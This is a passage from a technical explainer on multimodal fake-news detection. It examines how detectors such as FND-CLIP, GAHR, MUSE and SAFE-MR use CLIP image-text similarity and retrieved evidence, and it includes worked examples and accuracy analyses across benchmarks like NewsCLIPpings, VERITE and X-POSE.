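With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would classify the post as real at a cosine similarity of 0.30 and as fake at 0.20. The lower similarity shrinks the fused feature directly, and the smaller feature then receives a lower attention weight, 0.30 instead of 0.48. In this example the fused feature mainly counts towards real, so reducing its contribution moves the result towards fake.

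### Do the attention weights sum to one?

The attention weights in the example add up to 1.5, which is possible because a sigmoid treats each number separately. The paper describes this method. However, it also shows the attention weights for four actual posts, and these sum to exactly 1 in every case:

| Post | Similarity score | Text | Image | Fused | Similarity × fused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
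| Giant turtle | 0.829 | 0.415 | 0.118 | 0.467 | 0.39 |
| Knife attacks | 0.341 | 0.392 | 0.211 | 0.397 | 0.14 |
| Unknown flying object | 0.859 | 0.415 | 0.118 | 0.467 | 0.40 |
| Refugees at a station | 0.277 | 0.406 | 0.159 | 0.435 | 0.12 |

Independent sigmoids would be very unlikely to produce weights that sum to 1 four times. Either the experiments used softmax, which forces the weights to sum to 1, or Zhou and colleagues rescaled the weights for display. There appears to be no public code that would show which.

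Under softmax, one feature can gain weight only if another loses it, whereas sigmoids can raise or lower all three weights together. For a cosine of 0.30, applying softmax to the second-layer outputs gives weights of 0.50, 0.22 and 0.29, which changes the probability from 0.43 to 0.55. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the classifier would have been trained with whichever function the detector used.

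The published weights also help separate the effects of the two stages. The similarity scores must be the values after standardising and the sigmoid, since Zhou and colleagues use the term for the standardised cosine. The turtle post's score of 0.829 then corresponds to a cosine about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the refugee post's 0.277 to one about 1 standard deviation below. The paper presents the examples as evidence that FND-CLIP gives the fused feature less attention when similarity is low. The attention weight does fall, but only from 0.467 to 0.435 or 0.397. The total scaling of the fused feature, which is the attention weight times the similarity score, drops by a factor of about three, so most of the adjustment comes from the fixed formula rather than the trained module.

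The posts about the turtle and the flying object have identical attention weights to three decimals. This could be a copying error in the figure, or the module's output may hardly vary among posts with similar scores, which would make it less adaptive than the paper suggests. Four examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Cross-attention

Modality-wise attention gives the whole image a single weight. Cross-attention weights each image region based on the text and each word based on the image. Shen and colleagues use cross-attention in both directions in their 2026 detector, GAHR (Generativity-Aware Hierarchical Reasoning).

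In the text-to-image direction, the query u is CLIP's vector for the whole text. The candidates are vectors k₁, k₂ and so on, which DINOv2 produces for the regions of the image. Small trained layers first bring all vectors to a common length of d = 512. The score of region j is

s_j = (W_q u) · (W_k k_j) / (τ√d),

where W_q and W_k are tables of trained weights and τ, the temperature, is a constant that controls how selective the attention is. Softmax turns the scores into weights α_j, and the output is

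o = α₁ W_v k₁ + α₂ W_v k₂ + …,

with a third trained table W_v. For the image-to-text direction, CLIP's vector for the whole image is the query, and RoBERTa's vectors for the tokens are the candidates.

For example, a post might say that a bridge has collapsed in Murmansk and include a photograph with two regions, a broken bridge and a road sign. Suppose d = 2, the temperature τ = 1, and multiplication by the trained tables gives a query of (2, 1), a bridge key of (2, 0) and a sign key of (0, 1). The query's dot products with the keys are 4 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.83 and 0.71, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.89 for the bridge and 0.11 for the sign. If the bridge and sign have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is (0.89, 0.11), which mostly represents the bridge. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the bridge's weight to 0.99, and a temperature of 2 would lower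 it to 0.74. Shen and colleagues got their best results with intermediate temperatures and suggest that attention becomes too concentrated at low temperatures and too diffuse at high ones.

GAHR preserves image detail for longer than FND-CLIP, which joins the text to a single CLIP vector for the whole picture. In GAHR, an object in a corner of the picture still has its own vector when the model combines text and image. But GAHR uses only one query for the entire text. In the detector of Dong and colleagues, each text token has its own query, so "Murmansk" could give high weight to the sign while "bridge" gives high weight to the bridge. This weighting is finer but requires more computation, and Dong and colleagues limit their inputs to 31 tokens.

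### What cross-attention can miss

If the photograph of the bridge were from Chile and the sign in Spanish, the sign would be the most important clue in the post, but it would contribute only 11 percent of the output. *Cross-modal Consistency Learning with Fine-grained Fusion Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023) criticizes cross-attention in general because it gives low weights to regions with little relevance to the text, even though these regions may contradict it. The detector in that paper therefore checks the high-relevance parts for consistency and the low-relevance parts for inconsistency, and a selection module picks the main clue.

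The criticism is reasonable, but the tendency it describes is not inevitable. The tables W_q and W_k are trained on the verdict, so a network could learn to give road signs a high score for any text that names a place. That depends on whether the training data contain enough cases where doing so improves its verdicts.

A more basic limitation is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −3 and −5. A region can therefore get a high weight because it fits the text well or because the other regions fit even worse. The weights always sum to 1, even if nothing in the picture relates to the text, so they don't include the measure of overall match that FND-CLIP's cosine similarity provides.

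Later layers have to recover this information by comparing the two modalities, which GAHR can do at several points. Its global judgment starts with the two attention outputs, one for the image and one for the text. One branch mixes information between them through self-attention (attention among the members of a single sequence) and averages the results. Another multiplies the original outputs position by position. A trained gate blends the two branches, and the network combines the blend with the vectors for the whole text and the whole image to compute a single number z_G, which is positive for fake and negative for real.

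A second part, the local correction, returns to the individual words and image regions. It forms new queries from the attention outputs and uses them to extract a text summary and an image summary from the CLIP vectors. It then computes the difference and product of the two summaries, as the detector also does with two encodings of the same modality. When the text and image match poorly, the differences are large, and later layers can use them as evidence. Unlike similarity weighting, the local correction does not reduce any feature in this case.

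The correction has its own output z_L and a gate γ between 0 and 1, and the final probability is

ŷ = σ(z_G + γ z_L).

If z_G = −0.4, the global judgment alone gives a probability of 0.40. A correction of z_L = 1.5 with a gate of 0.6 adds 0.9 to z_G and raises the probability to 0.62, so details can overturn the general impression of a post. One weakness may remain because the new queries come from the earlier attention outputs. If the earlier attention gave the road sign little weight, the new queries may do the same, unless the network has learned to redirect them.

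Comparing text and image does not help when the two match but the claim is false. Shen and colleagues report such a failure on a fake post claiming that the Zibo Ceramics and Glass Museum had officially authorised an internet-famous attraction. The post's image had been generated to fit the claim. GAHR gave high weight to words such as "Glass" and to the parts of the image that show displays, and classified the post as real. FND-CLIP would have the same problem, because a high cosine similarity only increases the weight of the fused feature.

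### When the mismatch is the evidence

Similarity weighting seems to work against one purpose of a multimodal detector, which is to catch images paired with text that doesn't match them. If the mismatch in an out-of-context pair is large enough to lower its CLIP similarity, FND-CLIP shrinks the only feature whose projection head receives both image and text.

Other detectors treat a mismatch between text and image as a warning sign, which supports this worry. *SAFE* (2020), an early example, assumes that posts with unrelated text and images are more likely to be fake. It rescales the cosine to (1 + cos) / 2 and trains with a loss that associates low values with fake news. In *IDO*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that detection depends on incongruity, and that losses that force image and text representations to agree can destroy it. FND-CLIP has no such loss, but it might still hide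 incongruity by scaling down the fused feature.

One reply is that the size of the scaled feature still carries the signal, which is true to a point. In the worked example, lowering the cosine only made the fused feature smaller, yet the probability of fake rose from 0.43 to 0.65. The classifier had in effect used the fused feature as evidence of authenticity, so shrinking it weakened that evidence.

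The same mechanism can work in the wrong direction. Suppose the fused feature in the example were (1.0, 0.2) instead of (0.2, 1.0), because its head had detected a combination typical of fake news. The attention weights would all stay the same, since the average and the maximum do not change. The probability of fake would be 0.87 at a cosine of 0.30 but 0.76 at 0.20. The post would look more trustworthy when its image and text matched less well, because the detector would discount the evidence that it is fake.

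The size of the fused feature is also an ambiguous signal. It can be small because the similarity is low or because the projection head's output was already small, and the classifier cannot easily separate these cases once the features are added together. The size may also show that text and image disagree, but not how they disagree. A budget report with a stock photograph of coins and a flood report with a picture of a dry street could have the same low cosine similarity. The content of the fused feature could distinguish them, but when the similarity is two standard deviations below the mean, the weighting leaves only 12 percent of the feature's size.

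During training, the correction that reaches the fused head is also multiplied by the similarity weight w. Other things being equal, a post with a weight of 0.27 therefore affects the head about a third as much as one with a weight of 0.73. This makes the problem worse, because the head learns mostly from posts whose text and image match.

The text and image features also contain CLIP's vectors, and similarity weighting doesn't change them, so the information needed to find a mismatch is never completely lost. Suppose the text head outputs 1 for a flood and the image head outputs 1 in the same position for a dry street. Ignoring the attention weights, their sum is 2 only when both occur, so a classifier with a non-linear step between its layers can detect the contradiction by responding to sums above 1.5. But the two heads have to learn matching codes for each kind of contradiction without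 receiving the other modality's input. They probably won't learn many from a few hundred or a few thousand training posts.

Both replies show only that FND-CLIP could use a mismatch as evidence, not that it does. The ablations by Zhou and colleagues do not settle the question, because they remove the whole fused feature or the attention module, but never the similarity weight alone. Fixing w at 1 would have been the obvious test.

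### Other ways to use the similarity score

Ying, Hu and colleagues (2022), three of whom also worked on FND-CLIP, soon chose a different design in *Bootstrapping Multi-view Representations for Fake News Detection*. Their detector, BMR, keeps the fused feature at full size instead of scaling it by consistency. They argue that a combined feature contains more than the degree of match, for example a difference in emotion between text and image. BMR estimates consistency with a part of the network trained on real posts and on artificial mismatches made by swapping their images. The resulting score scales a separate trainable vector that represents the lack of a match. On the Chinese Weibo dataset, the network learned to use this vector only when the consistency score was near 0.5. This is odd for a vector meant to signal a mismatch, and suggests that the vector helped mainly when the match was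 uncertain.

Ying and colleagues also tested a version that uses the consistency score to reweight the text and image features. Its accuracy on Weibo was 0.864, compared with 0.918 for the full detector and 0.886 for a version without any fused feature. The F1 scores reported for the reweighted version would fit an accuracy nearer 0.83, so the loss may have been greater. A badly chosen weighting can therefore be worse than leaving out the fused feature. FND-CLIP uses similarity to weight the fused feature and leaves the text and image features unchanged at that stage, so this experiment does not test its rule directly.

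The model for that test was CAFE, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Cross-modal Ambiguity Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection*. CAFE represents the text and the image each as a probability distribution and measures their disagreement, or ambiguity, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It relies on the separate text and image features when ambiguity is low and on the relation between the modalities when it is high. That is roughly the reverse of FND-CLIP, which uses the fused feature most when text and image agree. (Ying and colleagues describe CAFE the other way round, as penalising the separate features when consistency is high, which makes it harder to know exactly what their imitation tested.)

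Zhou and colleagues criticise CAFE because it computes its weights with a fixed calculation that training cannot improve. The same objection applies to their own similarity weight. They froze CLIP, and the running mean and deviation come directly from the data, so training cannot adjust that step either. Only the modality-wise attention that follows is trainable.

MFF-Net, the detector in *Adaptive Learning of Consistency and Inconsistency Information for Fake News Detection* (2024), has separate features for consistency and inconsistency. It gives more weight to the inconsistency features when the CLIP cosine similarity between text and image is high, and to the consistency feature when it is low. The reasoning is that in a well-matched post, people look for the detail that doesn't fit, and in a poorly matched one, they look for what the text and image have in common. This would suit a miscaptioned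 photograph better than FND-CLIP's rule does, provided that the inconsistency features can detect the false detail.

These designs differ in which feature they strengthen when the cosine is low. Zhou, Hong and colleagues avoid that choice by learning from labelled posts what a given similarity implies. Their detector, IDO, stores text and image vectors from recent posts, keeping fake and real posts separate, and fits a bell curve to the cosines in each group. For a new post, it takes the height of the real curve at the post's cosine and subtracts the height of the fake curve. Suppose real posts have a mean cosine of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and fake posts a mean of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.08. At a cosine of 0.20, the real curve has a height of 1.08 and the fake curve 4.83, so the score is −3.75, which favours fake. The rule can also count both extremely low and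 extremely high cosines towards fake, which a single sliding scale cannot do. This happens when fake posts vary more in similarity than real ones, as in this example.

The score feeds directly into the verdict, so a low similarity can affect it without changing the size of another feature. Removing the score lowered IDO's accuracy only modestly, from 0.947 to 0.941 on Weibo, from 0.912 to 0.907 on GossipCop, a collection of entertainment news, and from 0.963 to 0.952 on the newer Weibo21. Another signal in the detector, the gap between what the text and the image each suggest about the post, contributed more, between 1.3 and 1.7 points. The printed formula adds the two signals with no explanation of their signs, although a high bell-curve score points to real news and a large gap is supposed to indicate fake news. The network may compensate during training, since it learns how to compute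 the gap. The small effect of the bell curves suggests that a better rule for the overall cosine would improve these detectors only slightly on such datasets.

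## What image-text similarity can and cannot show

The detectors described so far use CLIP's cosine similarity to weight features or adjust a verdict. How much this helps depends on how well that score predicts whether a post is true. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the posts in two of their datasets into bins by similarity score and compared the share of real news in each bin with the share in the whole dataset, which is about one half for Weibo and four fifths for GossipCop.

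On Weibo, the share of real news rises with image-text similarity. On GossipCop, it first falls and then rises sharply, so posts with a very poor match are more likely to be real than posts with a somewhat better one, possibly because entertainment news relies on portraits and CLIP often fails to connect a name with a face. Treating a poor match as a sign of fake news would therefore help somewhat on Weibo but would be misleading for the GossipCop posts with the lowest similarity.

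In the paper's four example posts, the lowest and highest similarity scores both belong to real posts, so no single cut-off separates real from fake among them.

### Thumbnails from reliable and unreliable outlets

*How does fake news use a thumbnail?* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test. Choi and colleagues suspected that unreliable outlets choose less relevant thumbnails to attract clicks. They collected 109,715 articles that nine outlets had shared on Twitter between January and August 2021. Five general news outlets (Fox News, the New York Post, Reuters, The Guardian and Slate) supplied 106,409 of these. The other 3,306 came from four outlets that an earlier study had classed as sources of falsehoods (Activist Post, Judicial Watch, End Time Headlines and WorldNetDaily). For each article, Choi and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the headline and the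 thumbnail, using the same version of CLIP as FND-CLIP.

The unreliable outlets had lower image-text similarity scores on average. The effect size was 0.596, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.545 among the 34,180 articles about COVID-19, and 0.594 among the 11,444 of these whose thumbnails showed no faces. Choi and colleagues tested the articles without faces separately because CLIP is poor at recognising people who are not famous. For instance, a headline quoting Jill Scott scored only 0.047 with its photograph.

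An effect size of 0.6 is medium by convention, but it is weak evidence about a single article. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random article from a general outlet scores higher than a random article from an unreliable one about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Flagging every article that scores below the midpoint between the two averages would flag 62 percent of the articles from unreliable outlets and 38 percent of the others. Since the general outlets published 32 times as many articles in this collection, only about 5 percent of the flagged articles would come from unreliable outlets.

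The labels also apply to outlets rather than articles, so an accurate story from WorldNetDaily counts as fake news. The study therefore shows a difference in how nine outlets choose pictures, which could partly reflect house style. Choi and colleagues caution that nine outlets may not represent a general pattern.

CLIP did better at the narrower task of finding thumbnails that do not represent the story. Choi and colleagues took matching headline-thumbnail pairs from reliable outlets, swapped headlines to create mismatches, and classified the pairs by a cut-off on the cosine, with 93.4 percent accuracy. The test favored CLIP because they had kept only the three quarters of pairs with the highest cosines as matches. They also inspected real articles about COVID-19 from the unreliable outlets, and judged 87 percent of the thumbnails unrepresentative among the 30 articles with the lowest cosines.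 A very low cosine is therefore a fairly good sign that a thumbnail does not represent the story, but they did not check whether those articles were false.

### How NewsCLIPpings builds out-of-context pairs

Similarity should be more informative for out-of-context pairs, where the falsehood lies in the pairing itself. Testing this takes many examples, and most researchers use NewsCLIPpings, a dataset that Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) generated automatically from captioned photographs in The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. For each caption, a program searched the collection for a different photograph that would look convincing.

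Random replacements would have been too easy. When Luo and colleagues gave CLIP a news caption with its true image and four random ones, it chose correctly 97.4 percent of the time. They therefore used four kinds of search:

| Search | Replacement image |
|---|---|
| Caption to image | The image with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption |
| Caption to caption | The image whose own caption is most similar to the given one |
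| Person | A photograph of the same person in a different context |
| Scene | A photograph of the same type of place at a different event |

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 earthquake, the scene search found a photo of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. To avoid accidental true matches, the program only paired a caption and a photo if their original items were at least 30 days apart. Except in the person search, the items' captions also could not share any named people, places or organisations.

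A final filter used CLIP's own scores to make the pairs harder for CLIP. Where possible, the program chose a replacement that CLIP scored as matching the caption at least as well as the true image. It then removed the pairs in which the replacement scored furthest below the true image, until CLIP scored the true image higher in exactly half of the remaining cases. Every caption appears once with its own image and once with a replacement, so the text alone cannot show whether the image is the true one.

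People also find the resulting pairs hard to judge. Luo and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of 200 pairs without being allowed to use a search engine. The workers accepted 96.2 percent of the true pairs but recognised only 35.0 percent of the mismatches, for an overall accuracy of 65.6 percent. Luo and colleagues' CLIP model, trained on the full dataset, reached 66.5 percent on the same pairs.

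### MUSE: a detector made of six cosines

By 2024, detectors for NewsCLIPpings included memory networks, transformers and large language models, and many also used evidence from the web. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues asked in *Similarity over Factuality* (2024) how much of this complexity was necessary. Their detector, MUSE ("multimodal similarities"), reduces each case to six cosine similarities and gives them to a small standard classifier.

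The six cosines come from CLIP, one for each pair among four items: the post's image, its caption, and an image and a text found through Google as evidence. The caption is the query for images, and the image is the query for texts. The search returns up to 10 images and 19 texts per post, and MUSE keeps only the retrieved image most similar to the post's image and the retrieved text most similar to its caption.

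Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the classifier on NewsCLIPpings. They then tested it there and on the 338 true and 324 out-of-context pairs of VERITE, the collection of real cases that includes the Murmansk bridge. With a small neural network as the classifier, the accuracies in percent were:

| Cosines available to the classifier | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption | 80.7 | 70.9 |
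| Image and retrieved image | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| Caption and retrieved text | 71.8 | 52.2 |
| These three together | 88.1 | 77.2 |
| All except image and caption | 85.6 | 69.7 |
| All six | 90.0 | 80.5 |

The image-caption cosine alone is therefore a useful sign of an out-of-context pair, and evidence adds nine or ten points. With all six cosines, MUSE beat SNIFFER, a fine-tuned vision-language model that uses evidence and scored 88.4 percent on NewsCLIPpings. MUSE also nearly equalled the best earlier detector, which scored 90.3 percent.

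A cosine from CLIP reaches 80.7 percent on pairs that Luo and colleagues had filtered to defeat CLIP, probably because they filtered with ViT-B/32, while MUSE uses a larger version, ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32, the six-cosine detector reached only 85.4 percent. FND-CLIP also uses ViT-B/32, so its similarity score would probably perform well below 80.7 percent on these pairs.

### Shortcuts instead of fact-checking

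Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that MUSE succeeds because the detector has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on the dataset without the reasoning the task is supposed to require. Here the shortcut is to label a pair true if its image and caption resemble each other and the evidence, and out of context otherwise.

This works because of how NewsCLIPpings was made. The true pairs come from four popular news sites, so a search often returns the original article or one very close to it. The median cosine between the post's image and the retrieved image is 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for mismatched ones. For caption and retrieved text, the medians are 0.63 and 0.32. The pattern can also be learned from very little data. A version of MUSE with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) remained accurate when trained on 1 percent of the training set,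 about 710 pairs, and kept some of its accuracy even with 36.

Human fact-checkers also check where a photograph has appeared before, and if a search finds only reports about another event, that is real evidence against the caption. But MUSE depends on the original article being online and easy to find, which is less common outside NewsCLIPpings. On VERITE, the median cosine similarity between caption and retrieved text is 0.32 for true pairs and 0.28 for out-of-context ones, so it is almost useless for telling them apart. MUSE correctly classified 89.9 percent of VERITE's true pairs but only 70.8 percent of the out-of-context ones.

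Miscaptioned images provide the strongest support for the shortcut argument. On VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, MUSE was 51.2 percent accurate, where guessing gives 50. It flagged 42 of the 338 miscaptioned pairs (12.4 percent) and 34 of the 338 true pairs (10.1 percent).

Here are the median cosines on VERITE:

| | Image and caption | Image and retrieved image | Caption and retrieved text |
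|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Out of context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Miscaptioned images have almost the same values as true posts in the first two columns. In the third, they match the evidence better than true posts do, which reverses the pattern from NewsCLIPpings. This is probably because many texts on the web repeat or debunk a well-known false claim in nearly the same words.

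A more elaborate network did not solve the problem. In the same study, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced AITR, which passes the CLIP vectors and the six cosines through four transformer layers and combines the layers' outputs with attention. It scored 93.3 percent on NewsCLIPpings and 81.0 percent on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs, but detected only 13.0 percent of the miscaptioned images. Without the six cosines, the first two scores fell to 89.4 and 71.0 percent, so even this network depended heavily on similarity.

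Part of the difficulty is that NewsCLIPpings contains no false captions to learn from. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, therefore had a vision-language model write false captions for true news photographs. One caption, for example, described a demonstration against austerity as one in favour of it. Their detector, LAMAR, estimates the CLIP vector of the true caption from the image and the posted caption, then uses this estimate to help classify the pair. On VERITE, it improved on earlier detectors by 4.3 percent in separating true from miscaptioned pairs. However, a photograph rarely contains enough information to reconstruct a true date or place.

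### Two cases where similarity fails

If the accurate report of a budget vote with a stock photograph of coins had an image-caption cosine of 0.17, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.23 would wrongly call it out of context. That cut-off is halfway between the NewsCLIPpings medians for true pairs (0.27) and mismatched pairs (0.19). Retrieved evidence could reinforce the error, since a search with the photograph might return pages about savings accounts, and a search with the caption might return pictures of parliament. The cosines between the caption and those pages, and between the photograph and those pictures, would also be low.

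Training on NewsCLIPpings cannot correct this error, because its true pairs are press photographs with their own captions rather than stories with decorative pictures. FND-CLIP is more likely to classify such a post correctly, because it can still rely on the text when a low cosine similarity shrinks the fused feature.

The opposite case is the Murmansk photograph whose caption moves the bridge collapse from 2020 to 2022. The caption matches the image on the bridge, the river and the collapse, so the cosine might be 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the true caption, and both are well above the cut-off. An image search might find the original 2020 report, with the same photograph (a cosine near 1) and a very similar text (perhaps 0.80). These scores all suggest that the post is true, although the date in the retrieved report proves the caption false.

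The second failure shows the difference between evidence that resembles a claim and evidence that supports it. A cosine reduces everything two texts have in common to one number, and changing a single year hardly affects it. Other small changes can be just as hard to detect. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites findings that models trained to match images with text are weak at negation, spatial relations and telling which person or object has a given attribute. A caption that mixes up which of two men was holding the weapon could therefore keep a high cosine.

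### What retrieved evidence adds

To catch the false date, a detector has to read the evidence and compare it with the claim. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-POSE, a collection of 5,704 posts from X built for this purpose. It has about equal numbers of accurate and misleading posts, with labels from Community Notes, and excludes edited and generated images.

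To gather evidence, a vision-language model rewrites the post as a clear claim, notes who, what, where, when and why, and writes search queries. The program then searches the web with the queries and the image, and removes social media pages and outlets with low credibility ratings. A second model extracts the passages that bear on the claim from the remaining results. One post in the collection claims to show a Muslim congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp. The search found that the photograph dates from 1978 and that the politician was born in 1982, which comparing the post's image with its text could not have revealed.

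In *XFacta*, a study of posts from X, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) compared using a post's image to search for texts with using its text to search for images. Searching with the text gave higher accuracy overall, but when they inspected individual cases, searching with the image was better at exposing out-of-context images. A search with the text tends to return pictures that look like the one in the post even when that one is out of context, while a search with the image can find where the photograph came from.

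### When the search fails

The search found no relevant passage for 919 of the 5,704 posts in X-POSE, or 16 percent. That share may be higher for new claims, because 49.9 percent of the retrieved articles appeared after the post, and a detector that checks a post within minutes of publication would not have had them. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also ran tests using only articles published before the post.

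A search can also return the false story itself. If ten sites copy one false report, a detector that counts agreement treats them as ten confirmations. Xiao and colleagues found that excluding websites with low credibility improved accuracy. However, many sites have no rating, including the sources of 18,536 of the 44,559 pages retrieved in X-POSE.

Tests can have the opposite problem, when the search finds an article in which a fact-checker has already given the answer. Researchers call this leaked evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, identified it automatically by looking for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for typical phrases in the text. Removing the fact-check of the claim is not enough because, as Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Credible, Unreliable or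 Leaked?*, other organisations may have checked the same claim or repeated the verdict. A detector with leaked evidence can score well on old claims but have little evidence to use when a false story is new. This is one reason LAMAR does not use retrieved evidence.

Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, measured the effect of missing and misleading evidence directly. Ni took 600 posts, 200 each from NewsCLIPpings, VERITE and XFacta, and changed only the evidence that came with them. The table compares AITR, the vision-language system E2LVLM and Ni's own SAFE-MR, with accuracy in percent:

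| Evidence | AITR | E2LVLM | SAFE-MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.4 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| 75 percent of key evidence removed | 64.1 | 68.1 | 75.6 |
| All external evidence removed | 60.4 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Unresolved conflict added | 65.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Misleading evidence added | 66.4 | 72.4 | 78.2 |

Without evidence, the three systems are almost equally weak, so most of SAFE-MR's advantage comes from how it uses the evidence the search finds. SAFE-MR splits a post into separate claims, estimates whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes them, and treats copies of one report as a single source. Misleading evidence lowers all three systems' scores by 6 to 11 points, a smaller drop than when they have no evidence.

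SAFE-MR also estimates whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict and can decline to give one, which is sensible when a search finds nothing. Ni reports that when SAFE-MR answers only the 80 percent of cases it ranks as safest, its error rate is 8.5 percent, compared with 13.8 percent when cases are selected by ordinary confidence. The size of this benefit is doubtful, because the figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the same paper. SAFE-MR's average error across all nine evidence conditions is about 22 percent. To reach 8.5 percent, it would have to be wrong on about three quarters of the cases it sets aside, which is much worse than tossing a coin.

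### Comparison with large vision-language models

A large vision-language model can read a retrieved article and reason about dates and names, which a cosine cannot do. Such models should therefore have a clear advantage with evidence. Ni tested ten detectors on the same three benchmarks, eight of which are shown here. SNIFFER, E2LVLM and TRUST-VL are vision-language models that their developers adapted to misinformation. The "CLIP with evidence" detector uses frozen CLIP vectors and the same retrieved evidence as SAFE-MR, but has only a simple classifier on top. The numbers are accuracies in percent:

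| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP feature fusion | 80.2 | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| MUSE | 86.8 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| AITR | 88.2 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| SNIFFER | 87.4 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| CLIP with evidence | 89.4 | 72.0 | 81.0 |
| E2LVLM | 89.4 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| TRUST-VL | 90.1 | 74.0 | 83.4 |
| SAFE-MR | 91.5 | 77.4 | 86.4 |

The differences are small on NewsCLIPpings, where similarity works well. They are larger on XFacta, which contains real posts with several kinds of falsehood. TRUST-VL leads MUSE by 12 points there. But the simple CLIP detector with evidence comes within 2.5 points of TRUST-VL on all three benchmarks, which suggests that good evidence matters at least as much as a large model.

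The VERITE column needs a different baseline. Ni used all 1,000 pairs, including the miscaptioned ones, and 66.2 percent of them are misleading. A program that always answered "misleading" would thus beat CLIP feature fusion and almost equal MUSE. (CLIP feature fusion is still better than such a program at telling the classes apart. Its F1, averaged over both classes, is 58.2 percent, and the constant answer would get 39.8.)

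Differences of a few points in this table may not mean much. Ni reports no significance tests and does not assume all the methods had the same evidence. Ni's results for MUSE also differ from the original ones. The detection rates Papadopoulos and colleagues published for the three groups in VERITE imply an accuracy of 57.5 percent on the full set, 10 points below Ni's figure. Ni's version of MUSE must have differed in its training, evidence or cut-off.

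An earlier comparison shows the same main pattern as Ni's. In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined a CLIP image encoder with a language model of 13 billion weights and trained the system on 198,253 examples with written reasoning. TRUST-VL scored 90.4 percent on the standard NewsCLIPpings test set, while OpenAI's general-purpose models scored 86.5 (GPT-4o) and 86.8 (o1). MUSE, which uses six cosine similarities and a small classifier, had reached 90.0 percent on the same set. On 400 pairs from VERITE, TRUST-VL scored 73.8 percent, o1 71.8 and GPT-4o 67.5.

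Vision-language models can also make CLIP's mistake. Tan (2026), in *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, observes that, when prompted directly, they may treat a weak thematic connection between image and text as proof that the two belong together. In Tan's preliminary test, a model had to decide whether a post was genuine or, if not, whether the text, the image or the pairing was at fault. The average F1 was 45.2 percent with a simple prompt and 63.4 percent with one that had clearer instructions and definitions. A general model's low score may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

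The earlier result held against more recent general models on X-POSE. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that TRENT, their own small network, consistently outperformed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4. TRENT uses frozen CLIP vectors and three cross-attention streams, which relate the text to the evidence, the image to the evidence, and the text to the image. It then takes the differences and products of the original vectors and the attention outputs to help the classifier distinguish support from contradiction. However, TRENT had the advantage of training on labelled posts from the same collection, and its pipeline used vision-language models to write the queries and select the passages. The result is a good argument for using a large model to find and read the evidence and a small trained network to give the verdict.

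## Reading the reported accuracy

Zhou and colleagues report accuracies of 0.907 on Weibo, 0.942 on Politifact (political news) and 0.880 on GossipCop (entertainment news). The three test sets differ greatly in size and in their share of fake posts, so the accuracies are hard to compare directly.

| | Weibo | Politifact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training posts | 7,532 | 379 | 10,010 |
| Test posts | 1,996 | 104 | 2,830 |
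| Fake share of test posts | about 50% | 28% | 19% |
| Accuracy of calling every post real | about 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| FND-CLIP's accuracy | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.880 |
| Recall for fake news | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.549 |
| Recall for real news | 0.914 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The highest score, on Politifact, is also the least certain. FND-CLIP classified 98 of the 104 test posts correctly, so a single post changes the accuracy by about one point. If the test posts are a random sample of similar posts, the Wilson formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy. For an observed accuracy p on n posts, the interval is

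(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

FND-CLIP classified 98 of the 104 test posts correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for accuracy of 0.88 to 0.97. Its recall for fake news is even less certain because only 29 of the posts are fake. It caught 26 of them, and the same formula gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.96. On the larger test sets, the accuracy is uncertain by little more than one percentage point in either direction.

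GossipCop has enough test posts, but most of them are real, so accuracy can be misleading. A program that called every post real would be right 2,285 times out of 2,830, an accuracy of 0.807. The published rates imply that FND-CLIP catches 299 of the 545 fakes and wrongly flags 94 real posts, so it gets 205 more posts right than that program but misses 45 percent of the fakes. An image-only version of FND-CLIP has an accuracy of 0.814 but catches only 18 fakes.

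### Choosing the best epoch

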